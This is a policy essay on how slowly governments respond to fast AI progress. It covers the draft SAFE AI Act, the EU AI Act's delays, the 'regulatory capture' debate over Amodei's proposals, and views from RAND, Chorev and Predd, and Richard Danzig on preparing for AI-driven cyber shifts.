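- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after the law passed. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

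Moving early can also fail. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. The EU adopted the law in 2024 but has since delayed some of its main rules, and it appointed the law's scientific panel on advanced models only in June 2026. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. European officials correctly judged that AI would matter, but they wrote rules for the uses they could already see. Early forecasters underestimated the market for computers because they, too, considered only the uses they could see.

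### Lag, self-interest and thin evidence

The New York Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and policy. A British member of Parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years rather than weeks or months. In May, Dean Ball and a co-author, who had worked on AI policy under presidents of different parties, wrote in an essay that Washington "lacks urgency" (quoted in Currier, 2026, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*).

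The stalled bills and CISA's two-month wait support this view, but the bank meeting and the quick June ban do not. American officials acted quickly when they already had the power to act, or thought they had, and slowly when they needed new powers from Congress. Speed did not guarantee good judgement, since the measure they imposed fastest had the least public evidence behind it.

Another objection is that the warnings serve the companies that give them. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

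Sacks has a reasonable argument. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them, but a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. A company that declares its model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful the model is. But the waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, including Amodei's, and OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1.

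Sacks, a venture capitalist, is not neutral either. In January 2025 he claimed that DeepSeek's success proved Trump right to cancel Biden's AI safety rules, arguing that China did not restrict its own companies in the same way. Meyer noted that China had recently adopted extensive rules of its own. Because both sides have something to gain, a leader would do better to check whether a warning is accurate than to judge the motives behind it. Mythos Preview's partners could do this within weeks by running the model and seeing whether it found real flaws.

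### Preparing for the worst, or for next month

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company suddenly announced the equivalent of a million top programmers. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) warned that such a capability could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 was a milder version of his scenario.

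In their online Foreign Affairs article *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst those forces might produce. Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare for an AI crisis whether or not they expect rapid progress.

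This advice avoids most of the risk of acting on thin evidence, because an unneeded plan does little harm. If officials had drafted a legal procedure in 2025 for blocking a dangerous model, they might not have had to improvise with export controls in June 2026. However, planning for the worst case can still take officials' limited time away from more likely cases.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, would spend more time on the present. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said the Defense Department already knew AI was important, so it did not need a wake-up call but did need "to get out of bed."

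Danzig compares a bureaucracy to an AI model, whose answers depend on the weights it acquired in training. The Army gives most weight to land, the Navy to the sea and the Air Force to the air. No service exists mainly for cyber operations, so cyber operations and AI, which is changing them fastest, get too little weight in budgets and promotions. The United States has a Cyber Command, but its military staff usually serve there for two or three years before returning to their main careers. Many of its civilians come from the National Security Agency and go back to intelligence work.

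Competition might correct this in business, where new companies replace old ones, but the Navy has no such competitors. Danzig also thinks officials alternate between today's emergencies and a distant future in which a perfect technology will solve everything, and neglect the months and years in between. In the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for one vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg told them this was a fantasy.

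Danzig's interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, had more often seen a different failure. Officials told him they understood how important AI was, then described one process it might speed up by 30 per cent within 18 months. Collins wanted them to think much bigger. Danzig agreed this was a problem and said the main remedies were more experts in senior posts and closer ties with AI companies.

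Danzig's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he doesn't measure how much AI the armed forces should have adopted by 2025. But he had predicted that whoever first used AI to find software flaws would gain a large but temporary advantage, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. CISA's problem that spring also fits his argument better than Chorev and Predd's. The agency knew about the model and had an obvious use for it, but lacked staff, access and instructions.
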